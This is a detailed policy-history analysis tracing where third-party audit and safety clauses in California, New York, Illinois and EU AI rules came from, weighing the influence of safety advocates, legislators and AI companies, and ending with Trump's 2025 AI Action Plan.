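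The second reason seems to have been a mistake. The staff called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills and treated New York's vote as evidence of their importance, but the bill New York passed no longer contained the audit clause that California's committee was partly copying. The staff's footnote links to an earlier print of the RAISE bill, and they also credited the bill with whistleblower protections that Bores had removed. If they read that print correctly, the audit clause survived his amendments of 16 May and was removed in those of 9 June, three days before both houses voted.

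The Working Group's report is a better source for the general idea that developers need outside scrutiny, but the clause's design didn't come from it. The report recommended third-party risk assessment, in which large numbers of outsiders with varied backgrounds look for dangers in the models themselves. The Working Group valued outsiders for their lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. The committee's clause instead required each developer to hire and pay an auditor to check its paperwork and practices against the developer's own protocol.

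The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is a more likely source. The analysis lists three other California bills that had raised questions about auditing AI, and two of them, AB 1018 and AB 1405, were hers. She was therefore already interested in audits, which might explain why the bill gained an audit requirement in her committee. Encode had praised the Working Group's advice on audits, but there is no record of Encode or the other sponsors asking for this clause.

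The 2030 start date was a response to people who had told the Working Group that the auditing field was immature and lacked agreed standards. The staff accepted that there were too few auditors but thought a legal duty would help create the market, and called four years a "runway". They also compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

By September, Wiener had removed the clause. The committee's second analysis lists the removal first among the concessions to opponents. The trade associations had more obvious reasons to want the clause removed than did Anthropic, which supported the narrowed bill.

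The audit requirement was removed in both states, which suggests that it was one of the first provisions legislators would give up. Its supporters did not insist on it either, since Encode kept backing both bills without it.

### How the clause came back in Illinois

The next known versions came from Illinois. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a bill requiring third-party audits on 3 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Representative Daniel Didech introduced HB 4705, whose official summary is almost identical.

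The House text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, takes most of its audit section from the clause discarded from SB 53. Both require the auditor to report any instance where the developer's plan "has not been stated clearly enough to determine whether" it complied, and to use at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models. These details are unusual enough to show that one text descends from the other or that they share a source.

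Illinois's drafters added a third task, which was to check whether the developer's redactions were reasonable and whether its statements might be misleading. Their audit section refers to a "public safety plan", while the rest of the bill calls the document a "public safety and child protection plan". The drafters probably pasted the section from an earlier draft that did not deal with children. It is unclear who wrote that draft. Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 and would have known the wording, but the committee had published it, so anyone could have copied it.

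Edly-Allen instead used SB 315, a placeholder bill that had been in the Senate since January 2025, and it became the law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that she filed the first substantive amendment on 11 May 2026 and three more between 19 and 21 May. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later.

The text that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bases its audit clause on a different, older bill, SB 1047. The two clauses share too many details to have been drafted independently. Both require a company to "annually retain" a third party to audit its compliance with one section of the act. In both, the audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and be signed by the lead auditor. Both also require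 the company to keep the full report for as long as the model is available, plus five years.

Illinois's audit clause therefore comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed twenty months earlier. Nathan Calvin's account of the drafting of SB 1047 doesn't settle who wrote the audit clause, because audits became compulsory only later, when committee staff were also rewriting the bill. Safety advocates are on record asking for audits in general and may well have helped with the wording.

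### Who changed the Illinois clause

The first version of SB 315 already required audits. At a hearing on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill "would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to Capitol News Illinois. Amendments the following week set out who could do an audit, what it should cover and how the auditor must protect confidential information.

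Capitol News Illinois attributes the amendments to requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. It doesn't identify which group sought which change, so this counts as a documented request only for the package as a whole. This is still the clearest evidence in any state that a safety advocate helped shape an audit clause that became law.

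Some of the changes can be linked to people only because they match what those people wanted, which is much weaker evidence of where the changes came from. The rules on auditors' qualifications address an objection from Curran, who later became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

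The confidentiality rules would have suited Anthropic and the other developers. An auditor may see unredacted versions of everything a company publishes under the act, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. But the company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The amendments also postponed the bill's deadline from 2027 to 2028, which helped developers, though the state agency might have wanted more time too.

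Safety advocates had the most obvious interest in a detailed public report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, a developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. SB 53's July clause would have required developers to send the state only a summary, which the public could not have obtained through a records request.

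The statute limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The duty to report safety incidents on time is in a different section, so the audit does not cover it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations in general. A company that fails to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

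Like SB 53, the Illinois law lets the state accept federal standards as an alternative to some of its own. But Illinois can accept them only if they require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override the law directly.

Several industry groups opposed the audits. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told the House that the bill created "an impossible compliance obligation" because the auditing profession it required did not exist. TechNet, another trade association, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments about safety without national standards or certifications. The complaint about the shortage of auditors had some merit, although the groups had other reasons to oppose the bill. California's committee had taken the shortage seriously enough to delay the audits until 2030.

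Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had also campaigned against the RAISE Act, called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would not affect the companies he described. He replied that $500 million would soon be "not that much money" in AI, but that argument applies more to future companies than to those that have to comply in 2028.

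### The companies' change of position

OpenAI and Anthropic came to support audits at different times, and neither did so in a single step.

| Date | Bill | Audit in the text? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Yes | Opposed the bill | Thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | No longer | Took no public position | Supported the bill |
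| April 2026 | Illinois SB 3261 | Yes | Backed a rival bill | Supported the bill |
| May 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Supported the bill | Supported the bill |

Anthropic's position changed less than it appears from SB 53 alone. In 2024 the company gave a cautious but favourable assessment of SB 1047, which included audits, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that it supported SB 3261. This shows that an audit requirement was not enough to make Anthropic oppose a bill. It doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted audits, since a company can back a bill while disliking some of its clauses.

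OpenAI changed its position more, and more quickly. In April 2026 it was backing SB 3444, which would have protected developers from civil liability when people used their models to cause a catastrophe, such as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people (PPC Land, 2026). Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass. By late May OpenAI had testified for SB 315, which gives developers no such immunity and requires them to hire auditors.

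OpenAI explained that it wanted a national standard for the most capable models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the company endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for one, and called the approach "reverse federalism". Illinois legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). But the audit was the main difference between Illinois's law and the other two, and Kudon complained that it violated the principle of a shared framework. OpenAI was probably willing to accept the audit to get a third state to adopt the rest.

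The companies also got things they wanted in Illinois. The amendments clarified that the act creates no civil liability. The final bill omitted HB 4705's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and its requirement that a developer's plan be good enough to prevent such a risk. Senator Bill Cunningham, who sponsored the bill OpenAI preferred, became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315 on 27 May, which suggests that the two sides had compromised.

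By 2026, large developers were accepting a much less burdensome audit than the one in SB 1047. They already had to publish and follow safety frameworks in California, so the Illinois auditor would mostly check compliance with existing duties. Developers that had signed the EU's code of practice had also accepted some outside evaluation. This makes their support less surprising, and it means that OpenAI's shift toward supporting audits reflects a change in the proposal as well as in the company.

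Companies supported the audit requirement but didn't originate it. Audits had been in at least four bills before OpenAI testified for one, and the wording Illinois used dates from 2024. At least one safety advocate had asked for stronger audits by then, and another helped revise the Illinois text. The request for stronger audits came before the companies' support, but that support makes it harder to argue that the request was what got the clause enacted.

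The companies have a stronger claim to some of the credit for the bill's passage. Legislators had twice removed audits when trade associations objected. In Illinois, where two leading developers supported the bill, legislators kept the audits despite similar objections. That is only one success, however, and Illinois had other advantages. California and New York had already enacted nearly all the other provisions, so legislators could concentrate on the audit instead of defending a whole new system. The bill also had prominent sponsors in both parties.

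Advocates may have influenced the companies too, for instance because a pending bill with a release ban made audits look like the better option. Private messages from the negotiations might show this. The public sequence of events is equally consistent with that explanation and with a company deciding for its own reasons that uniform state rules were worth the cost of an auditor.

### California's laws of September 2026

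Newsom signed two more bills on outside scrutiny of AI in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. Gizmodo's headline called them "AI industry-approved".

AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, which is relevant to the complaint Curran and TechNet made in Illinois, where the law describes a competent auditor but sets up no licence or list. Bauer-Kahan was already carrying the bill in July 2025, when her committee added audits to SB 53. The dates suggest that she was trying to build the auditing profession and create demand for it at the same time. Safety advocates had reason to welcome a registry, as did companies that wanted to know whom they could hire, but the known evidence points to Bauer-Kahan as its source.

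Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in early 2025 with the backing of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. Under the original version, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had some protection if sued for harm. Certification would have been voluntary, unlike the Illinois audit, which is mandatory.

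Fathom has a good claim to the idea behind SB 813, since it promoted this kind of certification from the start, but that doesn't establish who wrote the version Newsom signed. Fathom is also a borderline safety advocate, because its proposal was meant both to protect the public and to help companies manage their legal risk. OpenAI had sought protection from lawsuits in Illinois, so AI companies' support for such a bill would not be evidence that advocates had persuaded them.

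### Whether the incidents of 2026 explain the change

A rival explanation is that alarming events made audits acceptable and lobbying mattered little. Several incidents involving AI agents became public in the summer of 2026, including the Hugging Face incident of July. Legislators and companies may naturally have looked more favourably on outside checks afterwards.

The dates rule this out for Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill in May, it had passed both houses by 29 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, days before the Hugging Face incident. A company might have changed its position because of an earlier incident it had kept private, but legislators could not have responded to one they didn't know about.

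News about what AI models could do is a more plausible influence on the Illinois vote. Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director, testified that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon. Anthropic had also said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. These disclosures may have contributed to the unanimous House vote. They can't be the source of the audit clause, because Edly-Allen had filed her first bill with audits in February and its wording was older still.

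The July incidents could more plausibly have influenced the outcome in California, where Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 after they occurred. They could have won over legislators in the final weeks of the session or made a veto harder to justify. But both bills dated from 2025, and the proposals came from people who had been arguing for outside checks on AI for well over a year.

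## The EU code of practice: who drafted the safety chapter and what changed

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and the code of practice describes one way to meet them. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

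The EU code of practice lists its drafters on the title page, and one of them worked for a safety advocate. Authorship is therefore easier to establish than in the American cases, where the main difficulty is finding out who wrote a clause. It is less obvious whether a clause "came from" safety advocates when officials chose people from that field to write it.

### A voluntary way to comply with a binding law

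The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Legislators kept them broad so that they wouldn't go out of date. As Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance*, Europe's standards bodies would have needed years to supply the detail, so the code provides it.

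A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must still obey the Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, it must then show that its own methods are equally effective. Breaches of the Act can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The preamble to the early drafts warned that even following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

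The code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time. Soder and Prović contrast this with the roughly 33 models above the threshold in July 2025, but the gap is smaller than it looks because one company can have several such models.

The duties to evaluate models, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity came from Article 55, which preceded the code. The code's drafters decided how strict each duty would be in practice.

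### The nine drafters

The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for these rules, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. It divided them into four working groups, three of which wrote the safety chapter. The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), lists nine people on its title page.

| Drafter | Role | Position when appointed |
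|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Independent; formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Université de Montréal and Mila, the research institute he founded |
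| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit that works on AI policy |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | University of Cambridge; formerly a British government adviser |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Stanford University; former member of the European Parliament |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | Stanford University |
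| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | Centre for the Governance of AI |

The AI Office chose the code's drafters from "interested independent experts", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafts list the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence ("including absence of financial interests"), and a balance of gender and geography. Before the announcement, three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the candidates' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

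The drafters consistently describe themselves as independent. In a statement on the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the Act, they call themselves experts "with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". They don't mention non-profits, although Anderljung and Privitera each worked for one. In the drafts, they say the Act was their main guide and that the text reflects the work of hundreds of participants.

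### Advocates as appointed drafters

Only the Centre for the Governance of AI clearly fits the definition of a safety advocate, though the KIRA Center is a borderline case. Bengio campaigns on the dangers of AI, but he is a professor, not an organisation, and Zacherl had worked for a government institute. So people with a background in AI safety were prominent among the drafters, but few of the drafters were employed by safety advocates.

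The AI Office's criteria probably made it likely that the drafters would have links to AI safety research. People who knew how AI companies test models for biological or cyber risks, but had no financial interest in those companies, would usually have worked at a university, a government institute or a non-profit. The office would have had trouble finding capable drafters without such links.

We have excellent evidence that these nine people wrote the chapter, but much weaker evidence that any organization did. They wrote as appointees of the AI Office, and nothing shows that Anderljung's employer supplied text. It is also not public which of the nine wrote which clause. Crediting the whole chapter to safety advocates assumes that an employer's aims determine everything its staff do. Ignoring the drafters' backgrounds because they were working for the Commission at the time would be equally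 wrong. To judge whether a clause came from safety advocates, it is more useful to ask whether other competent drafters, starting from the same Act, would have written it too.

The inclusion of loss of control, which was on the list of systemic risks from the first draft, is weak evidence of the drafters' influence. Safety advocates fear this risk more than most people do, but almost any drafter would have included it because Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, already mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. Some of the wording on weapons also seems to come from that recital. The drafts refer to the "development, design, acquisition, and use" of weapons, and nearly the same words are in both the recital and the companies' White House commitments of July 2023.

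A minor item in the December 2024 draft is better evidence. The draft encouraged companies to consider six kinds of safety measure. Five are familiar, such as filtering training data. The sixth is "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" on a model's behaviour, which no company could offer for its large models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others, uses the phrase in its abstract. Bengio chaired the working group responsible for this part of the draft, and a different chair would probably not have thought of the sixth measure. It changed little, because the draft only encouraged companies to consider it.

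Some of the same people worked on the Californian texts. Anderljung reviewed the expert report that SB 53's drafters drew on. Rishi Bommasani, that report's first author, was a vice-chair of the European group on transparency. Similarities between the code and SB 53 are therefore weak evidence that two governments reached the same conclusion independently.

### How outsiders could influence the text

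Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The AI Office received 427 submissions to an initial consultation and another 354 on the first draft. Comments on the first draft were due by 28 November and the second draft came out on 19 December, so the chairs had three weeks to read the comments and rewrite the text. They admitted that they had mostly clarified it and that some passages were unchanged because they hadn't got to them.

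The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, has boxes explaining the main changes. These give the drafters' own reasons, which are rarely available for an American bill. But they attribute requests only to "providers", "respondents" or "stakeholders", so readers can learn that AI companies asked for something, but not whether the opposing request came from a safety group, a consumer organisation or a professor.

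Several safety advocates were involved. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work on AI governance, signed a joint letter in spring 2025 whose signatories described themselves as "engaged in detailed argument across the Code". Staff of the Future of Life Institute followed the process closely. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the organisation, whose members include companies and non-profits, contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. None of these statements connects a group with a particular change in the safety clauses. Without such a connection, the only evidence linking a safety group to a clause is that the text matches what the group wanted, though its staff may have discussed the clause with the drafters.

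### How the safety clauses changed

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) is the earliest version. It was short and left many questions open. The December draft was much more detailed, the March draft gave companies more freedom, and the July text is final.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
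| Risks every signatory must assess | Six, including loss of control and large-scale discrimination | Five; automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Four; discrimination removed in March |
| Safety framework | Required | Required, with suggested numerical targets | Required; targets removed in March |
| Report on each model | Sent before release | Sent by the time of release | Sent at release or shortly after |
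| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for some risks | Harder to avoid in March; two exemptions in July |
| Serious incidents | Incidents and near-misses | Incidents; near-misses encouraged | Incidents, with deadlines in July |
| Whistleblowers | Short clause on channels and protection | Longer clause with the main duties in EU law | Cut back to a reference to EU law |
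| Security of model weights | No fixed standard | RAND's third security level | Protection for unreleased weights |

#### The safety framework

Every version required a company to write a safety framework. Under the November draft, the company would define at least one level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards, and state when it would stop developing or using a model. One drafting principle was that if a model had a certain dangerous capability, certain precautions must be in place. METR had proposed this structure in 2023, and companies had promised something similar at the Seoul summit. The December draft cites a specific passage of the Seoul commitments, so the drafters certainly used them. METR has a good claim to have originated the idea, but the drafters could have got it from the companies' own policies.

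In December, the drafters added possible performance indicators, such as defining an unacceptable level for 100% of identified risks. LexisNexis (2025) reports that these were gone by March and describes a shift toward giving companies more freedom in how they met the code's aims. Soder and Prović write that the final framework resembles the policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had but is more specific, for example in requiring companies to define risk thresholds in advance.

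The companies had a clearer effect on the report that accompanies each model. Under the November draft, signatories had to send it to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. According to the December box, providers were "concerned" this might suggest they needed approval, so the drafters moved the deadline to the moment of release. By July, the code allowed companies to send the report shortly after release. The drafters also dropped a requirement that companies give the AI Office the same report they used internally. Respondents had argued that this requirement would lead legal departments to restrict research on risks.

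#### External evaluation

Under the November draft, companies were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model. The AI Office or a suitable outside evaluator could do the testing. The drafters left open the question of when such testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

Under the December version, a company needed outside assessors for a particular risk if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the European market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could do the work internally and explain why. According to the box, some respondents wanted stricter rules than in November, while others wanted a purely voluntary clause. Providers said that there were too few evaluators and that the clause could become "a de facto pre-approval regime".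 Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory testing before release. The resulting compromise moved toward the companies' position.

The next changes, by contrast, made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that criticised much of the March draft, welcomed them. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final text requires a company to use independent evaluators unless it can't appoint a qualified one or its model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply with the code. The second exemption resembles December's but is narrower, because a model no longer counts as a valid comparison just by being on the market.

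Europe therefore kept its requirement for external evaluation during the same months that California and New York dropped their audit clauses. European evaluators test the model itself, while the American audits would have checked whether a company had followed its framework. The December draft also required that kind of check, but let the company's own staff carry it out.

#### Incidents and whistleblowers

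The duty to report serious incidents comes from the Act. The November draft extended it to near-misses, which matter for preventing catastrophes. In December the drafters made reporting near-misses voluntary. They explained that one part of the November clause had mentioned near-misses and another hadn't, and did not attribute the change to any request.

The July text gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other harm. The cybersecurity category includes the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights to another computer. A company must therefore report a theft in Europe even if it hurts nobody, though not under SB 53 or New York's amended act. Safety advocates would have wanted this, but no public request from one predates the clause.

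Whistleblower protection changed the most. The November draft had a short clause requiring companies to have reporting channels and to tell staff about an AI Office mailbox, if one existed. "A variety of stakeholders" then asked the drafters to restate the main duties under the EU's whistleblower directive. The December draft did so at length, for instance requiring companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the March draft had "seemingly stripped back" these protections. Soder and Prović report that the final text only refers to the directive, which probably doesn't protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States.

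Safety advocates had argued hard for whistleblower protection in California, so this is evidence against the view that they controlled the European text through friendly drafters. The drafters may have thought it pointless to repeat the EU's whistleblower directive, but most leading developers are headquartered in the United States, where the directive is least useful.

#### Security and RAND

The November draft left the level of security open and included a question about what standard should apply. The December draft required companies to protect unreleased weights against well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged a higher level for companies that expected a foreign state to try to steal the weights.

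The benchmark comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels. Jeff Alstott co-wrote the report, but his influence on the security clause in Biden's executive order is inferred. The drafters of the European text, by contrast, named the report as their source.

The drafters say they added the level because of "feedback about making mitigations more concrete", and they chose RAND's standard for it. This doesn't show that RAND lobbied for the standard. Companies also had their own reasons to protect model weights worth a great deal of money.

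### The dispute over fundamental rights

The clearest losers were groups concerned with discrimination, privacy and child protection, who had won little before March and lost some of it then.

The November draft required every company to assess six risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. It mentioned privacy and other fundamental rights only as examples of further risks that companies "may identify", and listed the treatment of AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an open question. The December draft kept discrimination on the main list and added a second list of risks that companies would "commit to considering", including privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. That duty was weak, but stronger than in November. The March draft moved discrimination off the main list and described everything on the second list as risks for "potential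 consideration".

In *Civil society's urgent warning*, sixteen organisations and individuals protested to the Commission that companies could now choose which of these risks to look for. The sixteen included the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology. The external assessment covered only the systemic risks a company had identified, so it would also leave out any risk the company did not select. Representatives of the legislators who had negotiated the Act sent the Commission a similar complaint on 25 March.

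The drafters had defended the change in an explanatory note, and the letter answers three of their arguments:

- The drafters wanted compliance to be as easy as possible and had therefore built on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The letter replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child abuse material, so existing practice was a poor guide to what the Act required.
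- They thought that risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, such as a program that screens job applicants, and not in the underlying model. The letter replied that training and fine-tuning also create these risks, and that the Act gives model providers duties of their own.
- They read the Act as limiting systemic risks to those that come from a model's "high-impact capabilities". The letter replied that the Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights.

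The last argument is the most important, because the definition supports both sides. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and its significant effect may concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The first requirement supports the drafters on discrimination, since a weak model can reject job applicants because of their ethnicity as easily as a highly capable one, whereas only a very capable model could help a novice make a biological weapon. But the legislators would hardly have mentioned fundamental rights in the definition if they had thought that no risk to those rights could qualify, and Recital 110 gives discrimination as an example.

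Cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control stayed on the main list of risks, but discrimination didn't. Google and Microsoft had asked for discrimination to become optional, while two safety groups, The Future Society and Pour Demain, signed the protest. The outcome therefore wasn't simply a victory for safety advocates over rights groups. Companies already covered most of the remaining risks in their frameworks, so they had less reason to object to them. Safety advocates benefited from that overlap, whether or not they helped bring it about.

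The July text partly addressed the protest. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, among other types, when they look for additional systemic risks, but discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

### What the companies got from the process

Companies that develop large models had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They attended the general meetings and had separate workshops with the chairs. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and a fourth was due in the last week of March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) says that the chairs also planned workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, but by then only one round of drafting was left.

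Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, describes the drafting process using interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where participants voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They couldn't speak without permission or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said that civil society got a single workshop at the end, "when they told us there would only be minor changes possible."

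Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was less critical. He called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google had the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the companies were few but had more direct contact with the drafters.

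In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own web page, where it explains that it invited providers to dedicated workshops because the code was mainly meant for them. That may be a good reason for the workshops, but it means that the channels were different.

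Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it can be expected to emphasise the companies' power. Its best evidence is the papers that Google and Microsoft gave to EU member states about the December draft. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list, and the March draft made that change. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a shared source, such as a trade association's draft. The timing is consistent with the request having caused the change but doesn't prove it, and the chairs gave their own legal reasons. The papers also went to governments rather than to the chairs, although both companies were on the list for the workshops and could have made the same argument there.

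The study also criticises the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture had bought Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had several large technology companies as paying members. According to the study's sources, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments could affect which arguments the drafters noticed, but there is no evidence that any summary was distorted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, says in the study that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The two groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, as Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported.

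The companies also had an advantage because they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code that no major developer adopted would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had also expressed doubts. The US government added to the pressure with a letter objecting to the code. One civil society participant described the drafters' aim as giving the companies "enough to get them to sign". The joint protest letter said the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that companies would sign.

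Google signed the code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it wrote that the final version was closer to supporting Europe's "innovation and economic goals than where it began", though it still had concerns. This supports the claim that the text moved toward the companies, because a company still pressing for a lighter code had little to gain by praising the changes. But the companies didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the July text, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. An anonymous participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The safety chapter may have fared better partly because the companies were focused on fighting the copyright chapter.

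### Did the drafters write down what companies already did?

If the chapter mostly repeats companies' existing policies, its clauses can be explained without advocates. The best evidence on this comes from *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025). They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for practices or promises similar to each measure under the March draft's 16 safety commitments. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

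This strongly suggests that the drafters could have based much of the chapter on industry practice. The chairs say in their explanatory note that this was deliberate, at least for the overall framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thought the March draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and their voluntary international commitments.

But a quotation can be relevant to a measure without showing that the company accepts the duty. A company that says it "may" consult outside experts, for example, has published something relevant to a clause on external evaluation but hasn't committed to it. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't measure legal compliance. The test also requires quotations from only five of more than a dozen companies, so a measure can pass even if most of the industry has published nothing similar.

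The people who made the comparison also had an interest in its result. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a French safety advocacy group, and Michael Chen works for METR. Evidence that the code demanded little new helped safety advocates who wanted companies to accept it, just as SB 53's sponsors benefited from saying that their bill codified voluntary commitments. The Oxford institute that hosts the study also employed Ziosi, one of the code's vice-chairs, though she did not co-write the study. The quotations are still real, and anyone can check them against the companies' documents.

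The choice of draft also affects the result. By March, the drafters had removed or softened several provisions that companies disliked, so the March draft was bound to look more like industry practice than the November draft did. Comparing industry practice with the November draft would better show what the drafters wanted before the companies commented.

The code may also have influenced some of the companies' frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the code's first draft came out in November 2024, but Amazon, Cohere and xAI published theirs in February 2025, when they could already read two drafts of the code. Their promises at the Seoul summit gave them a separate reason to publish around then. Still, a lawyer writing a framework that month would have had good reason to check what European regulators were about to ask for.

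## Trump's executive actions on AI in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, and his administration has since opposed most AI regulation. It still adopted several measures that safety advocates had wanted. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended government testing of frontier models, stricter screening of synthetic DNA, and research on understanding and controlling AI systems. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Safety advocates may have persuaded the administration to adopt these measures, or other supporters whom it preferred may have done so.

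### The Action Plan and its 10,068 comments

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy took public suggestions until 15 March, and NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, put the 10,068 responses online. The plan came out on 23 July. The government's page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. IAPP's *AI in every home* explains that the plan, unlike an executive order, does not bind federal agencies.

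The plan gave the job of testing frontier models for national-security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Biden's administration had founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's Commerce Secretary renamed it seven weeks before the plan came out. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Anthropic asked the government in its March comment to keep the institute and expand its security testing. This request is documented, but it came from a company that already had a testing agreement.

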